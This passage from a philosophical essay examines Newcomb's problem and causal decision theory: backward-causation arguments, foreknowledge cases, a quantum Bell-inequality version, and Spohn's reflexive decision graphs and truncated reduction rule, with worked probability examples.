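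The mechanical description matters more to the choice of graph than these objections do, because it describes a common cause. The earlier arrangement of particles leads to the cheque and, a day later, to the choice, so an intervention on the choice would not change the cheque. Schmidt's dwarfs imply this when they explain that they can't nudge a person's particles hard enough to have a significant effect within 24 hours, because they could then make their own predictions false. A push strong enough to change the choice would therefore leave the old amount on the cheque, whereas the amount would change too if the choice caused it. Schmidt could reply that nobody in his story can give such a push, but then the players' sense of influence must be based on something other than the effects of an intervention.

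### Whether a perfect prediction must be an effect

A participant in the online discussion thread *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* argues for the arrow more directly, starting from the stipulation that the predictor is perfect. Suppose the prediction depends on some third thing, such as the agent's brain state. If this thing must always match the choice, it is "the choice in disguise". If it can fail to match, someone could fool the predictor, who is then not perfect. The participant concludes that the arrow must run from the choice to the prediction, and that two-boxers have brought in an assumption that causality can't flow backwards in time. The participant tests for causation by asking what else would change if the choice changed, and in this story the prediction would.

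Another participant responds by imagining a predictor who recorded the state of every atom a million years ago and computed the future from it. That state causes both the prediction, through the predictor's computer, and the choice, through the agent's brain. Given the laws of nature, the choice logically implies the earlier state but doesn't cause it. In the end, the two participants more or less agree that they are arguing about the word "cause".

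The disagreement is about more than wording, because the proposed test draws far too many arrows. In a deterministic world, a different choice would require a different past, so the test would count ordering tea as a cause of where atoms were a million years ago. The test would also reverse CDT's advice in Fisher's case, where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. If all carriers smoked and nobody else did, a change in whether someone smoked would require a change in their genes, so quitting would count as a way to prevent the cancer. One-boxers who want CDT to keep its usual advice to smokers need a stricter test.

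A conditional such as "if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" is called a backtracking counterfactual, because it reasons from a later change to an earlier one. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, describes the common view that the right choice depends on whether these conditionals are true. One-boxing seems rational if the prediction counterfactually depends on the choice, and otherwise the dominance argument seems to succeed. John Martin Fischer argued that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking conditionals and still rely on dominance, and Carlson argues that this fails. But CDT's "do" formula gives the result Fischer wanted even if the backtracking conditional is true, because an intervention leaves everything upstream of the act unchanged.

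Two-boxers can also argue that the prediction came before the decision, and effects don't precede their causes. This is a strong reason against the arrow in any version of the game that someone could stage today, but it isn't a conceptual proof, because time travel may be logically possible. Lewis believed that time travel was possible, and that a rational agent could have evidence of receiving news from the future.

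### News from the future

Lewis was unsure what such an agent should do. He described a fighter who could spend everything on armour for tomorrow's battle. The fighter learns from the future that he will survive, but not whether he bought the armour. "I have no idea," Lewis wrote in a 1982 letter that Bourne and Caddick Bourne quote, adding that there were excellent reasons both ways.

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that cases like this raise no new problems for CDT. Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge caused by the future events it is about, and supposes that it comes from an oracle. In Gallow's version of Lewis's case, the chance of survival is 90% with armour and 10% without, and the fighter values life ten times as much as savings. If he expects to buy the armour, he takes the oracle's news that he will survive to mean that he will survive wearing it, and going without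 would probably be fatal. If he expects not to buy it, he takes the news to mean that he will survive without it, so the armour would be a waste. CDT recommends buying if his probability of buying is above 1/5, and not buying if it is below. Gallow considers this dependence on self-prediction a real fault in CDT, but an old one that also arises without an oracle.

Another of Gallow's cases bears more directly on the added arrow. Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on either gift, and the oracle tells you that the gift you put it on will contain the toy. John Roberts, who devised cases of this type, argues that putting the sticker on your own gift is a rational way to get the toy, and therefore causes Santa to have given it to you. Gallow disagrees. In Gallow's graph, Santa's choice and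 yours both have arrows to the outcome. Another arrow runs backwards in time from the outcome to the oracle's earlier statement, but no arrow leads to Santa's choice.

The advice depends on whether you intervene before or after taking account of the oracle's statement. Suppose that, before the oracle spoke, the four combinations of toy and sticker were equally likely. Hitchcock intervenes first. If you put the sticker on your gift, the toy is equally likely to be yours or your sister's, and the oracle's statement then rules out its being hers. You are therefore certain to get the toy, and by the same reasoning you are certain to get coal if you put the sticker on her gift. Gallow takes account of the oracle's statement first, which leaves two possibilities: either your gift has both the toy and the sticker, or your sister's does. Intervening on the sticker doesn't change Santa's choice, so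 your probability of having the toy is 1/2 wherever you put the sticker. Hitchcock's order has the same effect on the recommendation as an arrow from the sticker to Santa's choice would, although the graph contains no such arrow.

Stern explains this effect in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*. Two independent causes of the same event become correlated once you learn that the event has occurred. In one example, a burglar will choose one of 1,000 houses at random, possibly yours, and break down its door. Your crystal ball shows your door on the ground tomorrow morning. You could kick it down now and hurt your foot. Once you know the door will fall, kicking it down lowers the probability that the burglar picks your house to 1/1000, because the kick explains the broken door. Yet the kick doesn't affect which house the burglar picks.

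Stern's solution is to treat the news as an intervention too. The agent deliberates as if something independent of both the kick and the burglar will bring the door down. This cuts the arrows into the fallen door, so the kick is no longer evidence about the burglar, and CDT advises against kicking. Stern admits that this departs from the usual rule of updating on what you have learned, but argues that a genuine choice must be independent of whatever the agent already has evidence about. Gallow objects that the method holds too much fixed. If you can take $1 or $100 and the oracle says you will soon be $100 richer, Stern's method may let you take the $1 and still count on being $100 richer. Gallow would take the $100 even if the oracle had foretold the $1, and would conclude in that case that the oracle was probably wrong.

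### Price: causation from the agent's point of view

The philosopher Huw Price draws a more radical lesson from foreknowledge. In a case that Bourne and Caddick Bourne discuss, God offers you a bet on a fair coin. A winning bet on heads pays £100, and a winning bet on tails pays £50. Satan, who can see the future, tells you that the coin lands tails about 99% of the time when you bet. Based on the coin's objective chances, a bet on heads is worth £50 and a bet on tails £25. Based on Satan's information, they are worth £1 and £49.50. Price thinks it is obvious that you should bet on tails.

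Price then turns the coin into a Newcomb problem. An opaque box will contain £1,000,000 if the coin lands tails at midnight and nothing if it lands heads, and you may also take a clear box containing £1,000. Satan says the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take only the opaque box and heads for 99% of those who take both. Price argues that anyone who used Satan's information in the first case should also use it here, and take one box. Lewis held that beliefs should normally match objective chances but made an exception for news from the future, so the argument challenges his support for two-boxing.

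Price defines causal dependence by its role in decisions, a proposal he calls EviCausalism. B depends causally on A if an expert agent working out the evidential value of bringing about A would give B a different probability once A was assumed. Under this definition, your choice of boxes does affect the coin, and in Newcomb's problem it affects the prediction, so the arrow belongs in the graph and CDT recommends taking one box.

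The argument from consistency is weaker than it looks. Gallow's version of CDT holds fixed anything that is causally independent of the choice, and uses all the agent's evidence to decide how probable it is. In the first case, this gives tails a probability of 0.99 whichever way you bet, so CDT recommends betting on tails. In the second, Satan's information makes the coin's result depend evidentially on your choice, but your choice still doesn't affect the coin, so taking both boxes gains £1,000 however it lands. A causalist can therefore listen to Satan in the first case and take both boxes in the second. Bourne and Caddick Bourne prefer a harsher defence, on which a causalist may ignore Satan both times and accept looking absurd.

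Price's definition can be accepted without that argument, but it then does little to persuade a two-boxer. If an arrow means that an expert follower of EDT would count the correlation, the arrow can't be an independent reason for agreeing with EDT. The definition lets someone who already accepts one-boxing describe it in causal language.

### A quantum version of Newcomb's problem

Physics offers a case in which the existence of backward arrows is a serious question. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, describes a game with two rows of sealed boxes, one with Alice in Amsterdam and the other with Charlie in Brisbane. Every box has a red button and a green button. Pressing one releases a ball of that colour marked +1 or −1, and each box works only once. For each pair of boxes, the host multiplies the two numbers. He averages the products for each combination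 of colours, with Alice's colour first, and computes:

F = ⟨red, red⟩ + ⟨red, green⟩ + ⟨green, red⟩ − ⟨green, green⟩

Suppose the numbers were already on the balls. Let a and a′ be the numbers on Alice's red and green balls in one pair of boxes, and b and b′ the numbers on Charlie's. The corresponding sum is a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′). Each number is +1 or −1, so one bracket is zero and the other is +2 or −2, which makes the total +2 or −2. Over many boxes, F should not exceed 2 unless the numbers are correlated with the buttons that Alice and Charlie choose. But F always comes out near 2√2, about 2.83.

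Alice can take $1,000 or play for a million dollars, which she wins if F is above 2.8. Almost everyone who plays wins. The host explains that the boxes somehow predicted which buttons people would press. Alice follows CDT, so she treats the numbers as fixed and ignores their correlation with her choice. She therefore expects F to be at most 2 and takes the $1,000.

A physics laboratory could run this game with pairs of entangled particles in place of the boxes and two types of measurement in place of the buttons. Quantum mechanics predicts the value 2√2. The bound of 2 is a version of Bell's theorem, which limits the correlations that local causes can produce if those causes are independent of the experimenters' choices. Cavalcanti shows that CDT's formula has the same mathematical form as the theories that obey this limit.

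Physicists disagree about what explains the correlations, and Cavalcanti considers four hypotheses. If each measurement influences the distant particle, or influences the past, Alice's choice affects F, and CDT advises her to play. If an earlier common cause fixes both the particles' behaviour and the experimenters' choices (a view called superdeterminism), CDT advises her not to play. Cavalcanti thinks CDT also advises against playing if the correlations have no causal explanation. Repeating the experiment can't show which hypothesis is correct, because all four fit the same results.

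Cavalcanti also argues that Alice will bet against quantum mechanics if she gives any credence to the hypotheses without an arrow. If that credence is ε, her expected value of F is at most 2ε + 2√2(1 − ε), which is below 2√2, and the host can set the winning mark between the two. But the prize depends on whether F passes the mark, not on F's average across hypotheses. With enough boxes, Alice's causal probability of winning is about 1 − ε, so playing is worth about (1 − ε) × $1,000,000. She should refuse only if ε exceeds 0.999. To exploit a smaller doubt, the host must change the payoffs. If ε is 0.01, offering her a safe $995,000 would be enough to make her turn down an almost certain million.

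Even with this correction, the game shows that two graphs can fit the same statistics and lead CDT to opposite choices. It doesn't follow that Newcomb's problem needs a backward arrow, because a predictor who studies the agent provides an ordinary common cause. In the quantum case, a common cause would have to be correlated with whatever process selected the measurements, even if that process was a reading of the cosmic background radiation, and few physicists find that credible.

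### Telling influence from correlation

The most obvious test for backward influence is to read the prediction and do the opposite. Cavalcanti points out that this takes no special free will, since a simple program could do it. Any agent who did this would make the prediction wrong, so a story in which the prediction always matches the choice has to keep the prediction hidden. Schmidt hides it by making the cheque undetectable. In the quantum case, anyone who could read the hidden variables could use them to send signals faster than light.

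A better test keeps the prediction sealed and assigns the act at random after the box is filled, as in the experiment that MacDermott and colleagues describe. A participant in the online thread suggests measuring a quantum bit and taking one box or two according to the result. If the contents depend on the agent's earlier state, they should match the act no more often than chance. If they match more often, either the act or the process that selected it is influencing the past, or the process was not independent. An arrow of strength 0.98 would show up within a few dozen games. Detecting one of 0.001, the weakest that could matter to the choice, would take about four million games, even at a threshold of only two standard errors.

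The predictor must be unable to predict the selecting process. An ordinary coin would not work in Schmidt's world, because the dwarfs could predict the toss, and the cheque would match the act without any backward influence. A superdeterminist can raise the same objection to any device, so the test can never completely exclude a hidden common cause, only make one less plausible by using selecting processes that are less and less likely to be connected with the prediction. A negative result would also not count against other readings of the arrow, including the suggestion that the agent may be the predictor's simulation and the account given by Spohn, who denies that his arrow represents backward causation.

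## The decision as a common cause of the act and the prediction

Spohn draws an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction, although he calls backward causation absurd. He treats this arrow as shorthand for a larger graph in which the agent's decision causes both the act and the prediction. Every arrow in that graph runs forward in time. He argues that a follower of CDT who accepts the larger graph should take one box.

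### Deciding and acting

The argument starts by distinguishing an act from the decision that causes it, which Spohn thinks most decision theorists fail to do clearly. They use "decision node" or "choice node" for the variable that describes what the agent physically does. Spohn calls that variable an act node and reserves "decision node" for the agent's state of mind in deciding, which includes the intention and the beliefs and desires behind the decision. Ordinary decision graphs leave out the decision node because they contain only the acts and events that an agent considers in making up their mind. Spohn calls a graph that includes it a reflexive decision graph, since the agent is reflecting on the causes of their own acts.

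The distinction matters because a decision can cause things other than the act. A poker player who decides to bluff may blush before touching the chips, and an opponent who notices can respond to the decision before the player acts. Spohn points out that people constantly read each other's intentions from faces, gestures and emotional reactions, and that we find someone eerie if only their acts reveal their intentions. He says his whole argument "stands and falls" with the possibility that decisions have side effects like these.

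### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle in which the side effect of a decision is worth more than anything the act can achieve. In Spohn's version, a scientist offers you $10,000 one evening if, at midnight, you intend to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours and then wear off. A reliable brain scanner, the "cerebroscope", checks whether you have the intention, and the payment depends only on its reading. You would happily put up with the sickness for $10,000, but you don't have to drink anything to get the money.

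The difficulty is that by noon the scanner will have done its work, and drinking will only make you ill. You can see this coming, so it seems that you can't sincerely intend to drink. If the sickness is as bad for you as losing $1,000 (a figure chosen for illustration), the payoffs are:

| | Scanner found the intention | Scanner found no intention |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | $9,000 | −$1,000 |
| Don't drink | $10,000 | $0 |

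Not drinking is $1,000 better in each column, just as two-boxing is in Newcomb's problem.

Spohn draws two reflexive graphs of this story. In the first, you decide at noon, and your decision affects only whether you drink, because the scanner took its reading the night before. CDT then recommends not drinking. In the second, you decide before midnight, and your decision affects both the scanner's reading and whether you drink at noon. Deciding to drink is now worth $9,000, and deciding not to is worth nothing. Even with an imperfect scanner, deciding to drink is better as long as it raises the probability of a positive reading by more than 0.1. So you decide to drink, and at noon you empty the glass "without wasting any further thought".

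Spohn says that nobody can plan to form the intention, collect the money and then not drink the toxin, though doing so would be worth the full $10,000. Being decided, as he uses the phrase, includes intending to stick to the decision and refusing to reconsider it. In a 2003 paper, he adds that if you leave open the slightest possibility of reconsidering, or merely hope that your body will reject the toxin, you don't have the intention, and the scientist is right not to pay you. But if you try your hardest to drink the toxin and your throat rejects it, you did have the intention and deserve the money.

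Spohn makes the same point about a woman who promises to marry a man and firmly changes her mind two weeks later. She may have been sincere both times, and an outsider can count two decisions. But she can't have planned on both, because if you plan to decide again, you haven't decided yet. A reflexive graph represents the agent's own view of the situation, so he allows each act node exactly one decision node as its parent.

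This explains what an early decision would be, but it doesn't prove that a rational person could make one about the toxin. The scientist does ask for an early decision, though, so the graph in which you decide before midnight fits the offer.

### Four graphs of Newcomb's problem

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way, which gives him four graphs. Two leave out the decision node and two include it.

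| Graph | Arrows, besides those from the act and the prediction to the money | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Take both boxes |
| With the added arrow | Act to prediction | Take one box |
| Reflexive version of the standard graph | Unknown common cause to decision and to prediction; decision to act | Take both boxes |
| Reflexive version of the graph with the added arrow | Decision to act and to prediction | Take one box |

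The reflexive version of the standard graph comes from Eells. Spohn finds Eells's case for two-boxing convincing if that graph is right. The predictor's success needs an explanation, and since neither the act nor the prediction causes the other, they must have a common cause. Spohn's "shamefully simple suggestion" is that this cause is the decision itself, so it need not be something obscure in the agent's past.

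On this suggestion, the agent decides, the predictor picks up signs of the decision and fills the box, and the agent then carries the decision out. No event affects an earlier one. The backward arrow appears only when we remove the decision node from the graph. The act and the prediction are still correlated, and the arrow from the act to the prediction represents that correlation. Spohn calls it a "shadow arrow" of the decision, the common cause that the smaller graph omits.

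CDT recommends one-boxing if it evaluates the decision. The decision node has no parents in Spohn's graph, so an intervention on it deletes no arrows, and the calculation is the same as for the added arrow. If the prediction matches the decision 99% of the time and the agent always carries the decision out, deciding on one box is worth $990,000 and deciding on both is worth $11,000. Genes and upbringing might affect both the decision and the prediction, in which case an intervention on the decision would cut the arrows from them to the decision. One-boxing would still be better if the decision's own influence on the prediction had a strength above 0.001.

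Intervening on the act gives a different answer on the same graph, because it deletes the arrow from the decision to the act and leaves the prediction unchanged. If someone had decided on one box and something then made them take both, they could expect $991,000 instead of $990,000. Spohn doesn't think anyone can choose this, for the same reason that you can't intend to drink the toxin while planning not to. A person who plans to grab the second box at the last moment has decided on two boxes, and the predictor will probably have predicted that.

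### Three smoking cases

Spohn recommends the same choice as EDT in Newcomb's problem, so he needs to show that his reasons are different. He does this with three stories about smoking.

In the true story, smoking causes cancer, and CDT advises against it. In the second story, which follows Fisher's suggestion, smoking is harmless, and a gene causes both the desire to smoke and lung cancer. CDT advises someone who has the desire to act on it. This story has the structure of Eells's graph. In the third story, the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route that doesn't involve smoking. Spohn says that you shouldn't smoke in this case, and shouldn't even want to. The desire is a common cause of smoking and cancer, just as the decision is a common cause of the act and the prediction in Spohn's graph of Newcomb's problem.

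In both of the invented stories, smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. Someone who applied EDT without taking account of their own desires would abstain in both. Spohn would smoke in the gene story and abstain only in the story where the desire to smoke causes cancer, so he isn't treating every correlation as a reason to act. To this extent, the smoking cases support his claim to be a causal decision theorist.

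His advice in the third story is harder to accept as it stands. If the desire is a craving that the smoker already has, it is already doing its harm, and CDT should recommend enjoying the cigarette. Abstaining makes sense only if the smoker can still control the cause of the cancer. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, the text of a later talk, Spohn himself observes that people can partly shape their desires but don't choose them as they choose meals from a menu. The story works better if the decision to smoke, rather than the desire, causes the cancer, perhaps by releasing some poisonous hormone. Someone with a craving could then protect themselves by deciding not to smoke, and CDT would clearly recommend that.

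Neal discusses a case that is closer to Newcomb's problem than the usual gene story, because the common cause affects how people decide rather than what they want. Everyone in this case wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless but correlated with cancer. A brain lesion causes cancer and also inclines people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. The philosopher Arif Ahmed had dismissed this kind of lesion as absurd, since a realistic one would also have to promote smoking among people who don't know about the correlation. Neal avoids this objection by supposing that there are no such people.

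The desire to smoke isn't evidence of the lesion here, because people with and without the lesion have it equally. Deciding to smoke is therefore bad news, and EDT seems to advise against it. Neal would smoke anyway. If you noticed that people who make rational decisions get cancer more often than others, you wouldn't expect to protect yourself by doing something you considered irrational. Neal adds that EDT would recommend paying a small sum to learn whether you have the lesion, even though you would then smoke either way.

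In the lesion case, Spohn's theory gives the same advice as Neal's. The lesion comes before the decision, and the decision has no effect on the cancer, so there is no reason to abstain and nothing to gain from paying for the test. They disagree only about Newcomb's problem. Neal thinks the influences that connect a person's choice to the prediction, such as their genes or the books they have read, are like the lesion, and that anyone who knew exactly what those influences were would see that taking both boxes is right. Spohn can agree about all of these influences, but he thinks the predictor is also responding to the decision.

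### Whether Spohn's theory is still CDT

Spohn's theory counts as causal decision theory by his own definition. He argues that two-boxing can't be what makes someone a causal decision theorist, because Eells took both boxes while defending a version of EDT. His definition rests instead on the principle of "no probabilities for acts", which he has defended since the 1970s and repeats in the later talk. When agents choose between several acts, their probabilities for performing each one play no part in working out which is best, so a model of their decision should leave those probabilities out. Given the usual theory of causal graphs, it follows that the acts have no causes in the model. An outside observer knows that the acts do have causes, but from the agent's point of view they are open and can be relevant to other events only by causing them.

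CDT usually evaluates an act by intervening on it, which recommends taking both boxes on Spohn's reflexive graph. Spohn gets one-boxing either by evaluating the decision instead, or by evaluating the act on the smaller graph, where the arrow to the prediction isn't an ordinary causal arrow. He admits that it represents an evidential relation, but defends it as a special case, allowed only because the intention itself is the common cause and every arrow in the full graph is an ordinary causal arrow.

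Two-boxers can accept all of that. If deciding early to take one box makes you likely to get a million dollars, then deciding early is worthwhile, just as taking a pill beforehand that made you a one-boxer would be. Causalists have long accepted the value of acquiring such a disposition. They can still say that someone who hasn't decided by the time the predictor finishes should take both boxes. So whether Spohn solves Newcomb's problem, rather than a similar one, depends on when people decide.

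### Deciding in front of the boxes

Unlike the scientist in the toxin puzzle, who asks for a decision by midnight, the predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't ask for one. Many people would first hear about the choice when they were already standing in front of the boxes, and a decision made then would have no effect on the prediction.

Neal defines the problem so that participants, even if they have considered it before, are still free to reconsider it and reach a different conclusion once the boxes are full. ("Free" has its everyday meaning here and doesn't imply that the choice is undetermined.) Neal objects that Spohn's position seems to contradict the common-sense idea that people can reconsider and give up a view they hold. If this freedom is part of the problem, Spohn's graph represents a different problem.

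Spohn anticipates the objection and replies that an agent who starts deliberating in front of the boxes need not decide there, because deliberation may reveal a commitment that the agent had all along. You have probably never asked yourself whether polar bears live in the wild in Africa, but you have been committed to an answer for years. He suggests that a rational person is similarly committed to one-boxing "simply by being rational", and that the predictor finds this out by observing how consistently rational the person is. Spohn concedes that it sounds strange to be committed on a matter you have never thought about. He says that this may be "the weak part" of his account of Newcomb's problem, though he insists that it is the only one and that his account of the toxin puzzle doesn't share it.

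The weakness is serious because careful people think about Newcomb's problem for years and reach opposite conclusions, whereas the answer about polar bears follows immediately from things you already believe. Spohn himself was an "ardent two-boxer" from 1976 until a few years before he wrote the paper. A predictor who examined him in 1980 would have found a firm commitment to taking both boxes. A much better predictor might have foreseen that he would change his mind, but only by detecting whatever was going to change it, since he hadn't yet decided to take one box. Whatever changed his mind would then be a common cause that came before the decision, as in Eells's graph, and Spohn agrees that two-boxing is rational in that case.

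Spohn's graph fits better if the agent settled the question before meeting the predictor and does not intend to reopen it. Commenters on the forum post *reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* disagree about whether anyone can do this. One complains that Spohn assumes without argument that people can, and says a past commitment is only a suggestion to your later self, who still has to decide whether to follow it. Another replies that people keep such commitments all the time, and describes resting partway through a planned 100 miles so that determination could overcome fatigue. A third sketches a short program that stores its decision in memory and later looks it up instead of deciding again.

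The program shows that some possible agents can decide early. People are less like the program, and the sceptical commenter points out that the toxin and the boxes are harder cases than ordinary weakness of will. Tiredness tempts you to abandon a plan you still think is best, whereas in front of the boxes you are tempted by an argument that taking both is rational. Spohn needs someone who can understand that argument and still refuse to reconsider the decision.

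### The decision as a process

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to defend one-boxing without assuming that the player has finished deciding when the predictor examines her. They treat a decision as a process that is under way at the examination and ends when the player takes one box or two. A rational person's beliefs, desires and intentions mostly fit together over time, and a choice is rational only if it fits them. The psychology that later produces the choice therefore also gives the predictor its clues. Viger and colleagues' "friendly amendment" to Spohn makes the first stage of the decision process the common cause. This allows the player to change her mind several times after the examination, which answers Neal's objection that people can reconsider.

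They compare the process to a golf swing. The ball has left the club before the follow-through begins, so the follow-through can't affect where it goes. But a golfer who doesn't follow through will hit bad shots, because people can't perform the first half of a good swing on its own. A golfer with a sore shoulder might reason that, whether she has hit the ball well or badly, she may as well stop swinging as soon as it is gone. Her argument has the same form as the dominance argument for two-boxing, and if she acts on it she will play badly. Similarly, most players who take the second box didn't strike the predictor as one-boxers. This includes players who talk themselves into one-boxing, conclude that the million must be there, and then take both boxes.

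The golfer's mistake is planning to stop, which spoils her swing before she reaches the ball. If she swung wholeheartedly and a cramp stopped her arms just after contact, the ball would land where it would have if she had followed through. Viger and colleagues accept the corresponding point about the boxes, writing that the player's final choice doesn't cause the million to be there and only reveals what she is like. They also agree that if she fell ill and a friend whom the predictor had never examined played in her place, the friend should take both boxes. The player's final choice, unlike the friend's, is connected with the prediction. But it has no more effect on the contents of the box than the friend's would, and CDT evaluates choices only by their effects.

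Neal also criticises the game-show story they use to introduce the problem. In it, a philosophy student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The predictor had examined her beforehand, asking only whether she was a philosophy student. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, since her classmates in the audience have just been scoffing at a one-boxer. Neal points out that she can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. It might as well be transparent, and most one-boxers would take both boxes if it were. The story makes two-boxers look foolish even though the student chose correctly. This flaw in the example doesn't affect the argument from coherence.

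The amendment is more damaging to Spohn's argument than its friendly tone suggests. If the player can change her mind after the examination, her final decision comes after the prediction and can't influence it. The first stage of her deliberation is then an earlier common cause of both the final decision and the prediction. This is the same as Eells's graph, except that it identifies the common cause he left unknown. Viger and colleagues still have a case for one-boxing, because players with the right psychology reliably leave with a million dollars. But at one point they describe the winning policy as acting "CDT-irrationally" in a game that rewards it. Spohn wants one-boxing to follow CDT's rules, which requires the player to finish deciding before the predictor examines her.

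## How removing the decision node produces the arrow

Suppose the player decided before the predictor examined her. The causal graph then has arrows from the decision to the act and to the prediction, but none between the act and the prediction. Spohn adds an arrow between them by deleting the decision node. He has a general rule for deleting a node from a causal graph and a special version for decision nodes, and only the special version makes the arrow run from the act to the earlier prediction.

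### Deleting a node from a causal graph

Leaving a variable out of a graph doesn't change how the remaining variables are correlated. If the missing variable was responsible for a correlation, the smaller graph needs a new arrow to account for it. Spohn assumes that the variables occur in a definite order and that arrows never point backwards in time. His general rule keeps every arrow that doesn't touch the deleted node and adds new ones in three cases.

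The simplest case is a chain. Rain makes pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. If we delete the node for wetness, the rule gives an arrow straight from rain to slipperiness. This arrow skips a step but still represents causation.

Deleting a common cause also produces an arrow. In the barometer graph, air pressure affects both the needle and the storm. If we delete pressure, the needle and the storm are still correlated, so by the rule we draw an arrow from the needle, which comes earlier, to the storm. This arrow doesn't mean that the needle affects the weather.

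The rarest case is shaped like the letter N. Suppose a child sometimes opens the barometer and pushes the needle to "low". The needle now has arrows from both the child and the pressure, and the pressure still has an arrow to the storm. With the barometer numbers used earlier, the probability of a storm is 0.45 whether or not the child has interfered. But when the needle is at "low", the probability of a storm depends on how the needle got there. The probability is 0.45 if the child pushed the needle and 0.73 if not. Once we delete the pressure, the needle's position alone can't account for this difference, so under the rule we draw arrows to the storm from both the child and the needle.

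In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn (2003) proved that the rule never misses an arrow that the remaining probabilities require, as long as the full graph obeys the causal Markov condition and has no superfluous arrows. The proof supposes that B still depends on A after we fix every other variable that precedes B, except the deleted node C. Fixing a variable normally blocks any correlation that passes through it. But if two arrows along the route point into the variable, fixing it opens the route, as seeing the needle did for the child and the storm. The only routes that can still be open are a direct arrow from A to B and the three routes through C that the rule covers.

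The rule can draw too many arrows. For example, a switch might determine whether a lamp will shine red or green if it comes on, while a meter registers only whether the lamp is lit. The switch affects the lamp and the lamp affects the meter, so deleting the lamp produces an arrow from the switch to the meter. But the switch and the meter are independent, because the meter doesn't respond to colour. An assumption called faithfulness excludes such cases by requiring every independence among the variables to follow from the arrangement of the arrows, not from the particular probabilities. If the full graph meets this condition, the reduced graph has exactly the arrows it needs. Almost all probability distributions that fit a graph are faithful to it.

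The theorem covers correlations, not interventions. In the barometer graph without pressure, no arrow leads into the needle, so intervening on the needle deletes no arrows. We would therefore calculate that pushing the needle to "low" raises the probability of a storm to 0.73, when the true probability is 0.45. Spohn concludes that any arrow in a small graph may turn out to represent a chain or a common cause in a larger one.

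### The special rule for decision nodes

The general rule doesn't give Spohn the arrow he wants. The decision is a common cause of the prediction and the act, and the prediction comes first, so removing the decision node adds an arrow from the prediction to the act. Intervening on the act deletes this arrow, leaving the standard graph, on which CDT recommends taking both boxes.

Spohn therefore uses a different procedure for decision nodes, which he calls truncated reduction:

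1. Delete the decision node and every arrow into or out of it.
2. Draw an arrow from each act that the decision governs to each of the decision's other effects, even if the effect came before the act.
3. Draw an arrow from each direct cause of the decision to each of those other effects.
4. Delete every arrow into the acts.

In Newcomb's problem, the decision affects only the act and the prediction, so step 2 draws an arrow from the act to the prediction. If the agent's upbringing influenced the decision, step 3 adds an arrow from upbringing to the prediction. Step 4 ensures that upbringing has no arrow to the act.

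An example with numbers shows how much depends on step 2. Suppose the agent is equally likely to decide on one box or on both and always acts as decided, and the predictor reads the decision correctly 99% of the time. Summing over the decisions gives these joint probabilities:

| | One box predicted | Two boxes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 |

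Either direction of the arrow fits this table:

General rule: P(prediction) × P(act | prediction)

Special rule: P(act) × P(prediction | act)

For the top left cell, both products are 0.5 × 0.99. Intervening on the act removes its factor from each product. Under the general rule, P(prediction) remains, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Under the special rule, P(prediction | act) remains, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

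The theorem guarantees that some arrow must join the act and the prediction, but it can't justify pointing the arrow backwards, because it takes the order in time for granted. (Faithfulness actually fails in this example. Once you know the act, learning the decision tells you nothing more about the prediction, though the arrows don't imply this. The failure does no harm, since the table shows that the act and the prediction are correlated.)

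The special rule doesn't make every correlation a reason to act. In Eells's graph, the decision affects only the act, so steps 2 and 3 add no arrows and CDT still recommends two-boxing. The rule also adds no arrows in the case of the gene that causes both smoking and cancer. In *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, an outline of a research project, Spohn observes that the natural world, unlike other people, responds to our mental states almost entirely through our actions. Truncated reduction therefore makes a difference mainly when other people are involved.

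Newcomb's problem has only one decision node. An agent who expects to make further decisions also needs a rule for taking into account how their own beliefs and desires might change. In 2012 Spohn thought nobody knew the right rule. *Reflective choice* (Spohn 2025) proposes one in which agents judge the possible changes as more or less favourable.

### Acts without probabilities or causes

Step 4 follows from the principle of "no probabilities for acts". As Ledwig quotes it in *The Rationality of Probabilities for Actions in Decision Theory*, the principle is that a decision model "must not explicitly or implicitly contain any subjective probabilities for acts". Such a model has a separate probability distribution over events for each available act, instead of a single distribution over both acts and events. Acts therefore have no causes in the agent's model, because if an act had a parent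 in the graph, the model would have to include the probability of the act given that parent.

Spohn's main argument for the principle is parsimony, since no decision rule he has seen, including EDT's, uses these probabilities to rank acts. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, discusses another argument, which applies if we measure probabilities by people's willingness to bet. Someone who mildly prefers tea to coffee might accept a bet that they will order coffee, and then order it to win. Their willingness to bet depends on whether the prize outweighs their preference, so it doesn't measure how likely they thought they were to order coffee.

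Spohn applies the principle only to the acts that the agent is currently choosing between, and only in the smaller model that remains after truncated reduction. He accepts everyday examples that seem to contradict it. Someone who plans to carry an umbrella if it rains, and thinks rain is 30% likely, can assign a 30% probability to carrying one, and people know that they will brush their teeth tonight. In a reflexive graph, before this reduction, agents have probabilities for both their decisions and their acts, and every act has a cause.

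The smaller model also solves a puzzle about self-knowledge. Spohn adopts Eells's condition that agents who are deciding know their decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead to their decision, and give it a probability of 1. But this situation is one possible value of a node inside the reflexive model, and the whole reflexive model is supposed to represent the same situation. So it seems that the model would have to contain itself.

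Spohn answers that the value of the node is the smaller model, which contains everything relevant to the choice. The reflexive model adds only the agent's belief that they are in that situation and whatever follows from this belief, such as a prediction of their own act. The prediction follows from the decision and does not help produce it. Spohn can therefore keep the principle while allowing agents to predict what they will do.

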